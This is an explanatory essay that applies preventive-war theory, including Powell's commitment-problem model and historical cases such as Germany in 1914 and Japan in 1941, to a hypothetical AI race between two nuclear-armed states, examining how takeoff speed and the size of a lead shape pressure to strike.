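# How takeoff speed and the size of a lead shape windows for preventive action in an AI race

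## What a window for preventive action is, and why speed and lead matter

A window for preventive action is a period when a state can still stop a rival from growing stronger, or can do so with smaller losses than it would suffer later. Scholars of war have used the idea to explain conflicts from Sparta's war with Athens to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Recent work applies it to artificial intelligence (AI), where one state might pull far ahead of another in a short time and the other would have to decide whether to let that happen.

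In a hypothetical AI race between two nuclear-armed states, A leads B. B's intelligence service reports that A's AI systems now do most of A's AI research, from proposing experiments and writing code to running tests and choosing what to try next, while human staff mostly watch and approve. B's analysts estimate that their own country's laboratories are about six months behind. A has threatened nobody and moved no troops, but B's leaders can see that mostly automated research might speed up a great deal, and that the results could change what A can demand of them.

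They can act to slow A's programme, offer A something in return for limits or inspections, or wait, spending more on their own laboratories and hoping that the gap stays tolerable. Whichever they choose, they are betting on how fast A's systems will improve and how far behind B really is.

The case closely resembles the world of late 2026. The United States and China lead AI development and both have nuclear weapons, and AI laboratories report that their systems do a growing share of AI research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to AI far beyond human ability.

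### Prevention and preemption

B's leaders are considering preventive action, which is the use of force, sabotage or coercion to stop an unfavourable shift in power that has not yet happened. Preemptive action means striking first because you believe the other side is about to attack. Governments often blur the two, as Washington and London did when they described the 2003 war against Iraq as preemption. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, separates them by motive. A state that preempts wants to strike first rather than second, while a state that acts preventively wants to fight sooner rather than later. The study's standard example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, which Israel launched because it expected a coordinated assault by its neighbours. For prevention, it uses Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility. No Iraqi attack was imminent,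 but Israel wanted to keep Iraq from becoming more dangerous later.

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Levy (2011) sums up the reasoning behind preventive war as "better now than later". A declining state expects to lose bargaining leverage, then face growing demands, and perhaps eventually fight a war on worse terms. So the fear that A might be able to dictate to them in a few years is enough to give B's leaders a motive to act, even if they don't think A is planning an attack.

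The distinction between preemption and prevention determines what B has to find out. To preempt, B's leaders need to know whether A has committed itself to an imminent attack. To act preventively, they need a forecast of A's future capabilities, which is usually less reliable, and a general view of how A would behave once it had them. The two situations also put pressure on different sides to attack. *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera's lecture notes for an MIT course, points out that an advantage in moving first gives both sides a reason to strike: if B gains by striking first, A gains by striking before B does. A coming shift in power mainly pushes the declining side to act, since the rising side usually does better by waiting. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one, which makes prevention more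 politically damaging.

Strategists use "crisis stability" to mean that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. "Arms race stability" means that neither side gains by building faster or breaking out of the existing balance. A and B could have crisis stability because no first strike could destroy either side's nuclear forces, and still lack arms race stability because each hopes to gain by getting better AI sooner.

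RAND treats preventive and preemptive attacks as ends of a continuum. It points to Osirak and the Cuban missile crisis as cases in between, where the threat was long-term but leaders thought they could head it off only by acting at once. B could face the same situation. Its motive would be preventive, but if A's research is accelerating, B's leaders might think they have weeks to decide, as is usual in preemption.

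### What B could do

Preventive action can be as mild as diplomatic pressure, such as a demand that A pause its most advanced work or face sanctions. Cyber sabotage of A's programme is more severe, and a military attack on A's data centres is more severe still and risks nuclear war. Levy reserves "preventive war" for military force, because broader definitions group too many different things together and make causes hard to assess. That concern applies here, since a finding about why states launch wars may not explain why they would plant malicious code.

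The wider term is still needed because much of the argument about AI concerns sabotage. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as an analogue of mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, some of B's listed options are much weaker than they appear.

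B can also respond without acting against A. It can build up its own forces, look for allies or try to reach an accommodation, and Levy expects a declining state to be less inclined toward preventive action when it has such alternatives. A state that waits can do a lot to prepare. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to AI-enabled forces, so that it avoids disaster whatever course the technology takes. Their advice is for the country B would be worried about, but B could follow it too.

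### Windows on both sides

A window of opportunity is a period in which a state can act against a rival on better terms than it will have later. B's is open now and closes as A's systems improve. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is exposed to a rival's superior power. B's opens once A has pulled ahead and lasts until B catches up or finds some way to protect itself.

A may also have a window. If A reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks (definitions vary), while B is still some months away, A can act against B's programme on better terms than it will have once B gets there. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks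 of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios. It puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, but finds preventive attack relatively more likely when the aim is to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is to prevent one. This is a structured judgement about events that have never occurred, so it deserves only moderate weight, but it does show why an account of preventive action should cover the leader's motives as well as the follower's fear.

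Leaders can also be wrong about whether a window exists, and B's leaders will act on the window they think they see. Van Evera calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality". Such mistakes are easy to make with AI, because nobody can count it like planes or missiles and, as Rendall and colleagues note, tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and frequently off target.

### What B fears: thresholds and decisive advantage

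A threshold is a level of capability that a rival believes must not be crossed, or after which acting would be too late. Levy argues that even a limited shift in power can provoke a strike if it crosses an important military threshold, and that the clearest example is the nuclear threshold. A threshold for AI is much harder to define. B might set it at the point when A's systems can do all of A's research unaided, or when they find a way to track B's submarines. *Promoting Stability* gives the lack of an obvious threshold as one reason why intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war.

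Most proposed thresholds are based on the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, requires enough superiority for complete world domination. This standard is relative, since technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also includes the ability to sustain the position indefinitely. This matters for B because it might tolerate two bad years but would not accept permanent subjection.

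Whether AI could give anyone such an advantage is disputed. The holder would have to push the damage it expects from nuclear retaliation below an unacceptable level, and Patell and Guest think this would require a set of demanding technical conditions. But they also argue that fear of such an advantage may be enough to tempt a state into preventive conflict. The strength of that fear depends on whether B's leaders think it reasonably likely that a decisive advantage is possible, that A is on course to get one, and that A would use it to threaten B's survival. Doubt about any of the three lowers the pressure to act, so A could try to reassure B's leaders by giving them reason to doubt at least one.

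### Why speed and lead are separate quantities

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability in research to far beyond it. Lead is how many months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. One can be high while the other is low. A could be two years ahead while AI barely advances, and B would have little to fear. AI could also advance rapidly in both countries at the same time, in which case the balance between them might hardly change.

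In a simple model, the gap in capability between states A and B is *r* × *L*, where *r* is the speed at which both advance and *L* is the number of months by which B trails A on the same path. Speed is measured in units of capability per month, with one unit equal to a month's progress at the old, human-driven pace. With a six-month lead at the old pace (*r* = 1), A is six units ahead. If both states move ten times faster, the same six-month lead is a gap of 60 units, or five years of progress at the old pace. The numbers are only illustrative, and a unit of capability need not turn into a unit of military power.

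Now suppose that only A speeds up. After six months, A has added 60 units and B has added six, so the gap has grown from six units to 60. At its old pace, B needs five years to reach A's current level, so the lead has grown from six months to five years. This is the compounding effect that Patell and Guest mention, in which a small initial lead grows into a much larger one. Speed and lead are separate measurements, but speed in one country can widen the lead.

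A lead can also shrink abruptly. An overhang is a stock of unused computing power or untried methods that can turn into a sudden gain in capability. If B has one, a six-month lead may shrink to two months. A fast takeoff may also leave B very little warning time, which is the time between the first sign a rival can detect and the point when acting no longer helps.

Put together, speed and lead give four combinations. The table states the pressure that each one supposedly creates.

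| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow lead** | Weak pressure: B expects to catch up and has time to bargain | Pressure on both sides: a few months might settle the contest |
| **Wide lead** | Slowly building pressure: B foresees a long decline but can look for other remedies | Strong pressure on B to act before A is out of reach |

These claims still need testing, but the older literature gives them some support. Levy argues that a rapid power shift leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or seek an accommodation, which makes a military response more likely. He also expects large and permanent shifts to provoke more prevention than small or temporary ones. But he describes the field as more a set of hypotheses than a developed theory, and the field's cases involve armies, railways and reactors.

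Each cell could turn out wrong. With a fast takeoff and a wide lead, B may not notice in time, or its leaders may dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than AGI, as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think this likely while superintelligence remains theoretical. They also find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, unless the rival's AI is evidently improving itself at explosive speed. In that case, they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba. With a fast takeoff and a narrow lead, B might wait because it expects A's advantage to be brief, unless it also expects the lead to compound. A slow takeoff with a wide lead gives B years to look for remedies, but also gives A years to turn its lead into military power. Even a slow takeoff with a narrow lead may create pressure to act. If A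 already has AGI and B is a few months from getting it, A's monopoly is about to end, so A has the closing window.

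## Why a rapid shift in power can lead to war when a slow one does not

If A's AI is pulling ahead, B's leaders have a motive to stop it. But a war could ruin both countries, and A would rather put one off, since its position improves every month. The two governments should therefore be able to find a deal that both prefer to war. Theories of preventive war try to explain why they might not reach one, and why a fast shift makes that failure more likely.

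### Types of window and what they do

Van Evera's *Causes of War* credits a 1987 article by Levy with the first published discussion of windows as a cause of war, though historians had long called some wars preventive. Decline here means relative decline, so B is declining if A's AI improves faster, even when B's own AI improves every month. Levy argues that the size of the shift matters because the stronger the rival becomes, the more the declining state would have to concede to avoid a later war.

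Van Evera distinguishes windows of opportunity from windows of vulnerability, and also sorts windows by length and cause. Long-term windows come from slow trends such as economic growth, and short-term ones from quick actions such as mobilising an army. The cause can be internal, meaning a change inside the states themselves, or diplomatic, as when a state briefly has more allies than usual. B's window is internal because it comes from research in A's laboratories, and its length depends on takeoff speed. It could be both an opportunity and a vulnerability if B believes it can stop A now but will later be helpless against it.

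A window can tempt the declining state to start a war, or just to run more risks. Van Evera describes a "touchstone" argument in which leaders provoke a crisis to test a rival's intentions, reasoning that a rival who fights now would have fought later anyway. B's leaders could likewise demand that A pause its research and take a refusal as proof of hostile plans. This is a poor test, since A might refuse only because it distrusts B.

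Van Evera thinks the rising state's preference for waiting doesn't cancel out this pressure, because windows also make disputes harder to settle. A rising state may hide its grievances to avoid provoking an attack, so nobody discusses them. It may also expect an attack and strike first. If the shift passes peacefully, the stronger state may demand privileges to match its new power, and the weaker one may refuse for fear that more demands will follow. But the most basic difficulty is that promises lose their value.

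### Why A's promises are not enough

Suppose A, the rising state, offers never to use its future strength against B. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that such an offer fails, even though both sides would prefer it to war, because both know the guarantee will be worthless once A is dominant. This commitment problem exists even if A's leaders are sincere, because they can't bind their successors and B will be too weak to enforce the agreement.

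Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares conflict between states to a contract dispute. Both parties should prefer arbitration because it is cheaper than court, but only if the loser can't ignore the ruling. States have no court above them to enforce a ruling. Most formal theories had attributed war to missing information, such as uncertainty about a rival's strength or resolve. Powell removes that uncertainty from his model and finds that states can still fight.

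### Powell's condition

In Powell's model, two states divide a stream of benefits, period after period, with each period's benefits worth 1. Either state can fight, which settles the division for good but destroys part of the stream. The condition for war uses four quantities:

- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 that arrives one period later. Patient states have a δ close to 1.
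- V is the value today of the whole stream, which equals 1/(1 − δ). Powell's own letter for it is B.
- M₁(t) is what the rising state, A, can expect to get by fighting in period t.
- M₂(t) is what the declining state, B, can expect to get by fighting in period t.

To keep B from fighting, A must offer it at least M₂(t). A can give B everything in the current period, which is worth 1. It can also promise B a share of the future, but next period A will be able to get M₁(t+1) by fighting, so B knows that A won't settle for less than that. The most that B can count on from the next period onward is V − M₁(t+1), which is worth δ[V − M₁(t+1)] today. If the two parts together come to less than M₂(t), no credible offer is good enough and B fights. Rearranging gives Powell's condition:

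δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the growth over one period in what A could get from a war, after discounting. The right side is what fighting would destroy. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in one period is larger than what fighting would destroy.

For example, suppose the whole stream is worth V = 1 and fighting destroys 0.2 of it. A has a 25% chance of winning a war today and B has a 75% chance, so fighting is worth 0.2 to A and 0.6 to B. If δ is 0.99 and A's war payoff rises by 0.4 in a single period, to 0.6, the left side is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2, or about 0.39. This exceeds the 0.2 that fighting would destroy, so B attacks. B expects 0.6 from fighting now and at most about 0.41 from waiting.

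Both states would do better with a permanent split of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. But B knows that A would abandon that split next period, when A could get 0.6 by fighting.

If the same rise comes in eight steps of 0.05, the left side stays below 0.05 at every step, so the condition never holds.

### How slow is slow enough

War can still occur when a shift in power doesn't meet Powell's condition at any step. In the model, the condition is sufficient for bargaining to break down, but not necessary. Krainin (2015) finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay.

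In the example with eight steps, B can look eight periods ahead, to when A's war payoff will be 0.6. Discounted to today, that is about 0.55, or 0.35 more than A's war payoff now. This increase is well above the 0.2 that fighting would destroy. Even if A gave B everything for those eight periods, it would not make up for B's permanent weakness afterward, because eight periods are a small part of a long future.

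A slow shift is safer when B can enjoy its present position for long enough that the later loss matters less. Applying Powell's reasoning to a steady shift over several years, with the same payoffs as before, gives these break-even times:

| Value today of a benefit worth 1 that arrives in a year | Longest shift that still gives B a reason to fight |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | Just under 4 years |
| 0.95 | About 8 years |
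| 0.99 | About 40 years |

Nobody can measure a government's discount factor this precisely, but the table shows how much B's decision depends on it. Leaders who care mainly about the next few years could accept a shift that takes a decade, while leaders who think about their country's position for generations might not. A shift that takes only a year or two gives B a reason to fight in every row. Levy suggests that elections may shorten leaders' time horizons, since a war would hurt leaders politically now, while they can leave the effects of decline to their successors. But he also cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains, which would lead them to give decline more weight.

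AI could produce the kind of delay Krainin describes. Suppose A's power hardly changes while people do most of the research, then rises steeply once AI does it. At first the steep rise is too far off to justify a war. B's incentive to fight peaks just before the rise, so years of calm wouldn't show that B was willing to accept it.

Slow competition is also dangerous, because deterrence costs money. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell models this as a separate cause of war that requires no shift in power. In his model, if states are very patient and the fighting cost is 0.2, at least one state prefers war when together they spend more than a fifth of their resources defending the status quo.

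### The speed of diplomacy

A period in Powell's model is the time between one offer and the next, which in practice is roughly how long governments need to renegotiate a bargain. Whether a shift in power meets Powell's condition therefore depends on its speed relative to the speed of diplomacy. Suppose A's war payoff rises by 0.4 over eight months. If A and B can agree on new terms every month, B faces eight small shifts, but if a new agreement takes eight months, B faces one large shift that meets the condition.

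Faster talks help only to a limited extent because they divide the shift into smaller steps without reducing its total size, which a patient B will care about. Talks help more if they limit the shift itself. Van Evera says that when windows exist, states reach agreements easily only if those agreements freeze relative power. He thinks this is rarely possible because diplomacy usually can't control the forces that create windows. AI may be a partial exception because A's government could order its laboratories to slow down, but B would still need a way to check that they had.

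Speed also does harm that the equation leaves out. Van Evera argues that windows make governments hurry diplomacy and overlook workable solutions. For the first three days of the Cuban missile crisis, most American policymakers found the case for an air strike compelling. They developed the idea of a naval quarantine only on the fourth day, and in a faster crisis they might not have thought of it. Levy adds that leaders who don't know how far a rival will rise may judge by how fast it is rising. If B sees A's systems improve quickly for a few months, it may conclude that A is heading for dominance, although progress could soon level off.

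### First strikes and concessions

Powell's reasoning also connects prevention with preemption. If attacking first improves a state's chance of winning, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the opportunity to attack first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe this as equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. With patient states and a fighting cost of 0.2, bargaining fails if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when its rival does. A rising state's chance of winning has to grow by the same amount to cause a preventive war. So B could face both pressures at once if A's research was accelerating and a surprise attack on A's programme would work much better than one A expected.

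Concessions can also raise the risk of war if they shift power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights, territories that gave whoever held them a military advantage. A might try to reassure B by giving it advanced chips or access to A's best AI systems, but these would strengthen B and allow it to demand more. Powell draws on a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which such bargaining stays peaceful as long as small concessions cause only small changes in power, but can end in war if a concession causes a sudden jump.

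### States that expect deep decline

In Dale Copeland's dynamic differentials theory, as Levy summarises it, a shift in power is more likely to cause preventive war in a bipolar system, where two states are far stronger than the rest, than in a system with several great powers. With several great powers, a declining state has a better chance of finding allies to help it deter its rival later. It also has more to fear from fighting, because a war could leave it exposed to a third power. The AI race between the United States and China looks more like the bipolar case, since a follower would have few potential allies with comparable AI.

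Copeland also argues that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected economic and military decline and saw war as the lesser of two evils. Levy calls this an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing.

Powell's arithmetic shows how a state that will probably lose can still prefer to fight, because it expects to do even worse in peace. Suppose B has a 40% chance of winning now and expects it to fall to 5%, and war still destroys 0.2. B gets 0.32 on average by fighting now. If it is very patient, it gets at most about 0.24 by waiting. Levy also points to psychological evidence that people tend to take bigger risks when facing losses.

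### Where the model may not fit

Powell assumes that both states see the shift coming and that no agreement can stop it. But B's leaders would have only estimates of A's progress, and a hidden or uncertain shift changes the problem. Powell also puts all kinds of power on one scale, whereas a large gain in AI capability may bring only a small gain in military power. In Van Evera's example, an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to win, so a shift from being outnumbered two to one to outnumbering the rival two to one creates no window, because neither side could conquer the other before or after.

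The destructiveness of war matters even more between nuclear powers. If war always destroys more than half of what is at stake, no shift in the odds can satisfy Powell's condition, because A's chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 percentage points. But a decisive strategic advantage might also let A win with little destruction. Suppose war today would destroy 0.8 of what is at stake and leave each side with an expected 0.1, while in the next period A could win almost without loss and expect 0.95. B could then count on only about 0.05 in peace, so it would prefer to fight now despite the destruction.

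This helps explain why the possibility of a decisive advantage is so frightening, but the conclusion depends on the questionable assumption that losing its independence is as bad for a state as losing its whole population. The model gives both outcomes its lowest payoff, zero. Real leaders might well choose subjection over annihilation.

It is also unclear whether B could settle anything by force. War in Powell's basic model eliminates one side, so the winner never faces the loser again. Sabotage would harm B much less than war would, but A could repair the damage and resume its research. Levy notes that if a rival can rebuild within a few years, the benefits of a strike may be too temporary to justify the risk. Once A recovered, B would face the same shift in power again, and A would have a new grievance.

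Van Evera finds windows less dangerous when the declining state can offset its decline by other means, or when the two states have few conflicts of interest, but he thinks these conditions are rare. Even so, Levy knows of no war that the preventive motive alone was enough to cause.

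## How often states have acted on closing windows

Historians disagree about how much closing windows matter. A. J. P. Taylor concluded that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Marc Trachtenberg reports that most other historians give purely military fears of this kind a marginal role at best. Van Evera, who cites both, also lists political scientists who doubt that windows are very dangerous, including Richard Ned Lebow in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984). A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler suggest that the rising state is more likely to start the war than the declining one.

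Part of the disagreement is about whether to count every war in which a preventive motive was present, or only those in which it mattered. Finding the motive is much easier than showing that it mattered, because it can be present in a war that would have happened anyway. With either count, A's and B's leaders would also need to know how many windows closed without war to estimate how often a closing window ends in war.

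### Testing the theory on three cases

The most direct way to test whether windows cause war would be to check whether wars are more common in times and places with large windows. Van Evera thinks collecting the data would take a massive effort, so he tests the steps that would lead from a window to war. If windows cause war in the way he describes, states that see one should make more threats, trust agreements less, hurry their diplomacy and think more about attacking. They should do so more as the window grows, and their leaders should give the window as the reason.

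He looks for this behaviour in Japan in 1940–41, Germany from 1933 to 1945 and the United States from 1950 to 1954. He chose these cases partly because they are well documented and partly because Germany and Japan saw very large windows. Choosing cases this way makes it easier to see how windows work, but it means the cases can't show how often windows lead to war.

Van Evera uses the German case to compare the effect of windows with that of Hitler's ideology, which pointed mainly toward conquest in the east. In 1933, Britain and France together spent about twice as much on arms as Germany did, and Hitler spoke of peace. By 1937 and 1938, Germany was spending about twice as much as they were, and he became openly threatening. In 1940 he attacked westward, telling his generals that time favoured their opponents and that the Soviet army was too weak to be dangerous for the moment. Van Evera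 concludes that ideology explains the war against the Jews, that only windows explain the wars in the west, and that both explain the invasion of the Soviet Union.

Hitler had written that a conflict with France would make sense as a means of expanding elsewhere, so his ideology did leave room for a western war. The evidence explains the order and timing of his attacks better than it explains why he wanted to conquer other countries.

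In the American case, the predicted war did not happen. US defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, which gave the United States a large but temporary advantage over the Soviet Union. American policy hardened as the advantage grew. In 1950 and 1951, Washington planned only a mild response if the Soviets cut off West Berlin. From 1952, it planned to send forces to reopen the routes, and to fight a general war if the Soviets attacked the city. In September 1953, Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the best moment.

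Van Evera counts the absence of an American preventive war as a failed test. He thinks the window was only moderate and that American leaders expected a war to be very costly. They also expected to fall from superiority to parity, not to weakness, so they had less to fear from waiting. He infers that such windows can lead states to risk war without leading them to start one.

He still considers the evidence fairly strong, because few other theories predict such large changes in behaviour at these particular times. He argues that perhaps ten of the wars he discusses, from the Peloponnesian War to Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, would not have started without a window, real or imagined. But each case depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. That judgement is much more convincing for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which is hard to imagine without a sense that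 time was running out, than for the American Civil War.

### Why the same fear leads to war only sometimes

States can worry about a rival's growth for decades without attacking. Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, argues that leaders become more likely to attack when they come to believe they have only a limited time to act. He distinguishes the pressure leaders feel during a crisis, which lasts days or weeks, from a slower pressure that can build before any crisis begins. He thinks the slower kind has a strong influence for three years at most, because the weapons and alliances that produce it tend to change by then.

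In Paul's account, time pressure makes other causes of war more dangerous. A temporary military advantage matters more if leaders expect to lose it soon. So does an ally who may not stay loyal, or a war plan that works only if the attacker moves quickly. In several of his cases the attackers had a fairly definite idea of when their chance would disappear:

| Attack | What the attacker feared | When it expected this |
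|---|---|---|
| Japan on Russia, February 1904 | A larger Russian fleet and army in the Far East | Fleet by 1905, army by 1906–07 |
| Germany in the west, August 1914 | Russian railways and army reforms | 1916–17 |
| Japan on the United States, December 1941 | American reinforcements in the Philippines, then a much larger US navy | March 1942 for the reinforcements |
| Pakistan on India, September 1965 | India's five-year rearmament programme | Late 1960s |

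Paul also describes times when the same states held back. Many Japanese leaders wanted to attack Russia in 1895 and 1902 but thought their forces were too weak. By 1904 they had better ships and torpedoes, and a treaty with Britain that would discourage other powers from joining Russia. President Sadat of Egypt called 1971 "the year of decision" for retaking the Sinai from Israel, then waited because the Soviet weapons he needed hadn't arrived. He attacked in 1973, when he believed that his army was at its peak and that he would soon lose Soviet support as relations between Washington and Moscow improved. Pakistan passed up a chance to attack India in 1962 when President Kennedy strongly opposed it.

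In these cases, a state that feared the future acted only if it also had a plan it thought could work and some confidence that stronger powers would stay out.

Paul calls his study preliminary. He selects cases to illustrate the argument, and nearly all of them are wars. Time pressure is also hard to separate from the shift in power itself, since leaders who see the balance turning against them will almost always feel that time is short. The cases where states waited help because they show leaders with similar fears making different choices, but there are too few to tell how much time pressure adds.

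### Preemptive wars are rarer

In a 1995 article, Dan Reiter counted 67 wars since 1815 and classified only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's clash with the United States in Korea in 1950, and Israel's war with its neighbours in 1967. He concluded that preemptive wars almost never happen, and that fear of an imminent attack was never enough on its own to cause one. RAND also calls preemptive attacks "quite rare", and notes that Israel chose not to attack Egypt first in October 1973 because the political drawbacks outweighed a considerable military advantage.

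Van Evera replies that three major wars in 180 years are enough to worry about, and that almost no cause of war is sufficient by itself. He leaves Korea, which he considers an opportunistic attack, off his own list and adds Hitler's invasions of Norway and the Low Countries in 1940 and probably the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. He and Reiter agree that the First World War was preemptive, but disagree about which country's actions made it so.

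Reiter's count covers only preemption, so it doesn't show that preventive wars are rare. It is also little help in estimating the danger in a particular crisis, because three out of 67 is the share of wars that were preemptive, not the share of tense crises in which one side attacked first.

### Germany in 1914

Germany's generals had been watching Russia for years, and they expected its new railways to give it easy access to Central Europe by 1916 and its military power to grow by 40% by 1917. Paul quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, telling senior officers in December 1912 that war was inevitable and "the sooner the better". In May 1914, Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that any further delay would reduce their chances.

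The closing date came as much from Germany's war plan as from Russia's growth. Levy explains that German generals were confident they could defeat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to defeat Russia and France together. Their plan to defeat France first assumed that Russia would need more than six weeks to mobilise, so reports that Russia had cut its timetable by five to seven days were alarming.

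The crisis that led to war had a different origin, the assassination of the Austrian heir, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, in June 1914. Germany then encouraged Austria to attack Serbia. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, knew this might bring in Russia and its allies. Van Evera thinks Bethmann considered the window too small to justify starting a general war, but large enough to justify risking one.

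The crisis then moved quickly. Russia began preliminary mobilisation on 25–26 July. By 29 July, Bethmann and the Kaiser were trying to restrain Austria, and a compromise that would have stopped Austrian troops at Belgrade was gaining support. The next day, news of further Russian preparations reached Berlin. Moltke argued that if talks continued and failed, Germany would enter the war in the worst possible conditions, and Bethmann gave up trying to restrain Austria. Russia decided on full mobilisation that day. Germany mobilised on 1 August and attacked the Belgian fortress of Liège on the night of 4–5 August.

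At the start of summer 1914, Germany's leaders had a window of about three years. Within a week of Russia's first preparations, they believed that every hour of delay put them further behind. They were willing to run risks because power was slowly shifting against them, and the race to mobilise left them almost no time to reconsider.

Historians dispute how much of this was prevention. Bethmann admitted in early 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", but by then he had reason to prefer that explanation because it made Germany look fearful rather than greedy. The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen blames German ambition. Levy, drawing on the historian Fritz Fischer, says German leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. The historian Luigi Albertini put heavy responsibility on the Russian foreign minister for mobilising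 before diplomacy had failed. Lebow, in an earlier book, found that Russian, German and French leaders had all exaggerated each other's preparations.

These accounts are mostly compatible, since a government can want an empire and also fear that it will soon be too weak to get one. They leave open whether Germany would have let the window close without the assassination. Germany had done nothing decisive about Russia in the year and a half after the December 1912 meeting.

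### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders faced several deadlines at once. They had begun a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States had not responded in earnest until France fell in 1940. Van Evera says this gave Japan a naval advantage in the Pacific in 1941–42, which new American ships would end by 1944. The war in Europe had also left British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia poorly defended. In July 1941, the United States imposed an oil embargo that would exhaust Japan's stocks within two years. Planners preferred to attack in winter, when the Soviet Union would find it hard to strike Japan from the north.

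On 21 July 1941, Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told other leaders that Japan had a chance of defeating the United States but that the chance was shrinking. He said it would be difficult to cope with the Americans by the second half of 1942. In September, the government gave itself until 10 October to decide whether to go to war.

That deadline slipped, but the pressure to decide quickly remained. In mid-October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, thought a compromise with Washington was possible. General Hideki Tojo objected that arranging one would take too long, and soon replaced Konoye as prime minister. On 23 October the army's chief of staff refused to spend four or five days on further study. A week later, two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days.

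In this haste, Japan's top policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win, though it was planning to attack a country with about ten times Japan's industrial power. The navy didn't tell the group about its plan to strike Pearl Harbor, and after the war some officials claimed they would have opposed the attack.

Scholars disagree about what kind of decline Japan feared most. Van Evera emphasises the military balance and the oil embargo. Copeland, as Levy reports, traces the decision to go to war back to the trade restrictions of the Depression, which threatened to cut Japan off from the resources it needed. But Japan wanted an empire before it had reason to fear running out of oil. An army plan from July 1940, a year before the embargo, already called for using the "favorable opportunity" in Asia to build a self-sufficient economic sphere. The fear of running out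 of oil made Japan's leaders willing to fight the United States for an empire.

The embargo was also the only deadline that a deal could have removed. But Tojo doubted that the United States would keep a deal once it was stronger, which is the commitment problem that Powell describes. Van Evera suggests that a war delayed until the spring of 1942 might never have happened, because Japan was counting on a German victory that by then looked doubtful. If he is right, a few more months of negotiation could have mattered more than any change in the balance of power.

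### Windows that closed quietly

Most of these studies start with wars and work backward to find windows. This makes windows look more dangerous than they are, because those that closed without an attack are rarely studied. Suppose ten windows led to war. The chance of war was 50% if ten others closed peacefully but 5% if 190 did, and the list of wars would be the same in both cases.

Levy gives several examples of windows that states didn't use. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century. The United States let its atomic monopoly end without attacking the Soviet Union, and later let China acquire nuclear weapons too. Britain and France didn't fight Germany in 1936, when it was still much weaker than it would be three years later. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders feared a preventive war would produce an unstable peace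 that nobody considered legitimate. Levy also cites the explanation that Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary.

States have also used or considered limited strikes instead of war. Besides its Osirak raid, Israel bombed a Syrian facility in 2007. American leaders considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 but decided against it. These cases are closer to sabotaging an AI programme than the two world wars are. But Israel attacked a small number of known sites in states without nuclear weapons, so its success is a poor guide to what B could do to A.

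Large statistical studies could in principle count the quiet cases as well as the wars, but Levy warns that the standard data on national power may miss the changes leaders fear most. The data measure things such as armies, economies and populations. These hardly changed when Russia finished a railway or Egypt bought a shipment of Czech arms, but Levy thinks such sudden shifts in power helped to cause wars. An AI breakthrough could change what A's leaders can do long before it appears in any of these figures.

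### Excuses and hidden motives

Leaders' statements about windows are also unreliable evidence. Van Evera notes that Hitler relied heavily on window arguments in 1939 to persuade reluctant generals to fight. The generals' fear of decline may have been real, but Hitler had wanted to expand for years. Levy says American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as their main justification for the wars of 1991 and 2003. In cases like these, a window might have caused the war or only made it easier to justify.

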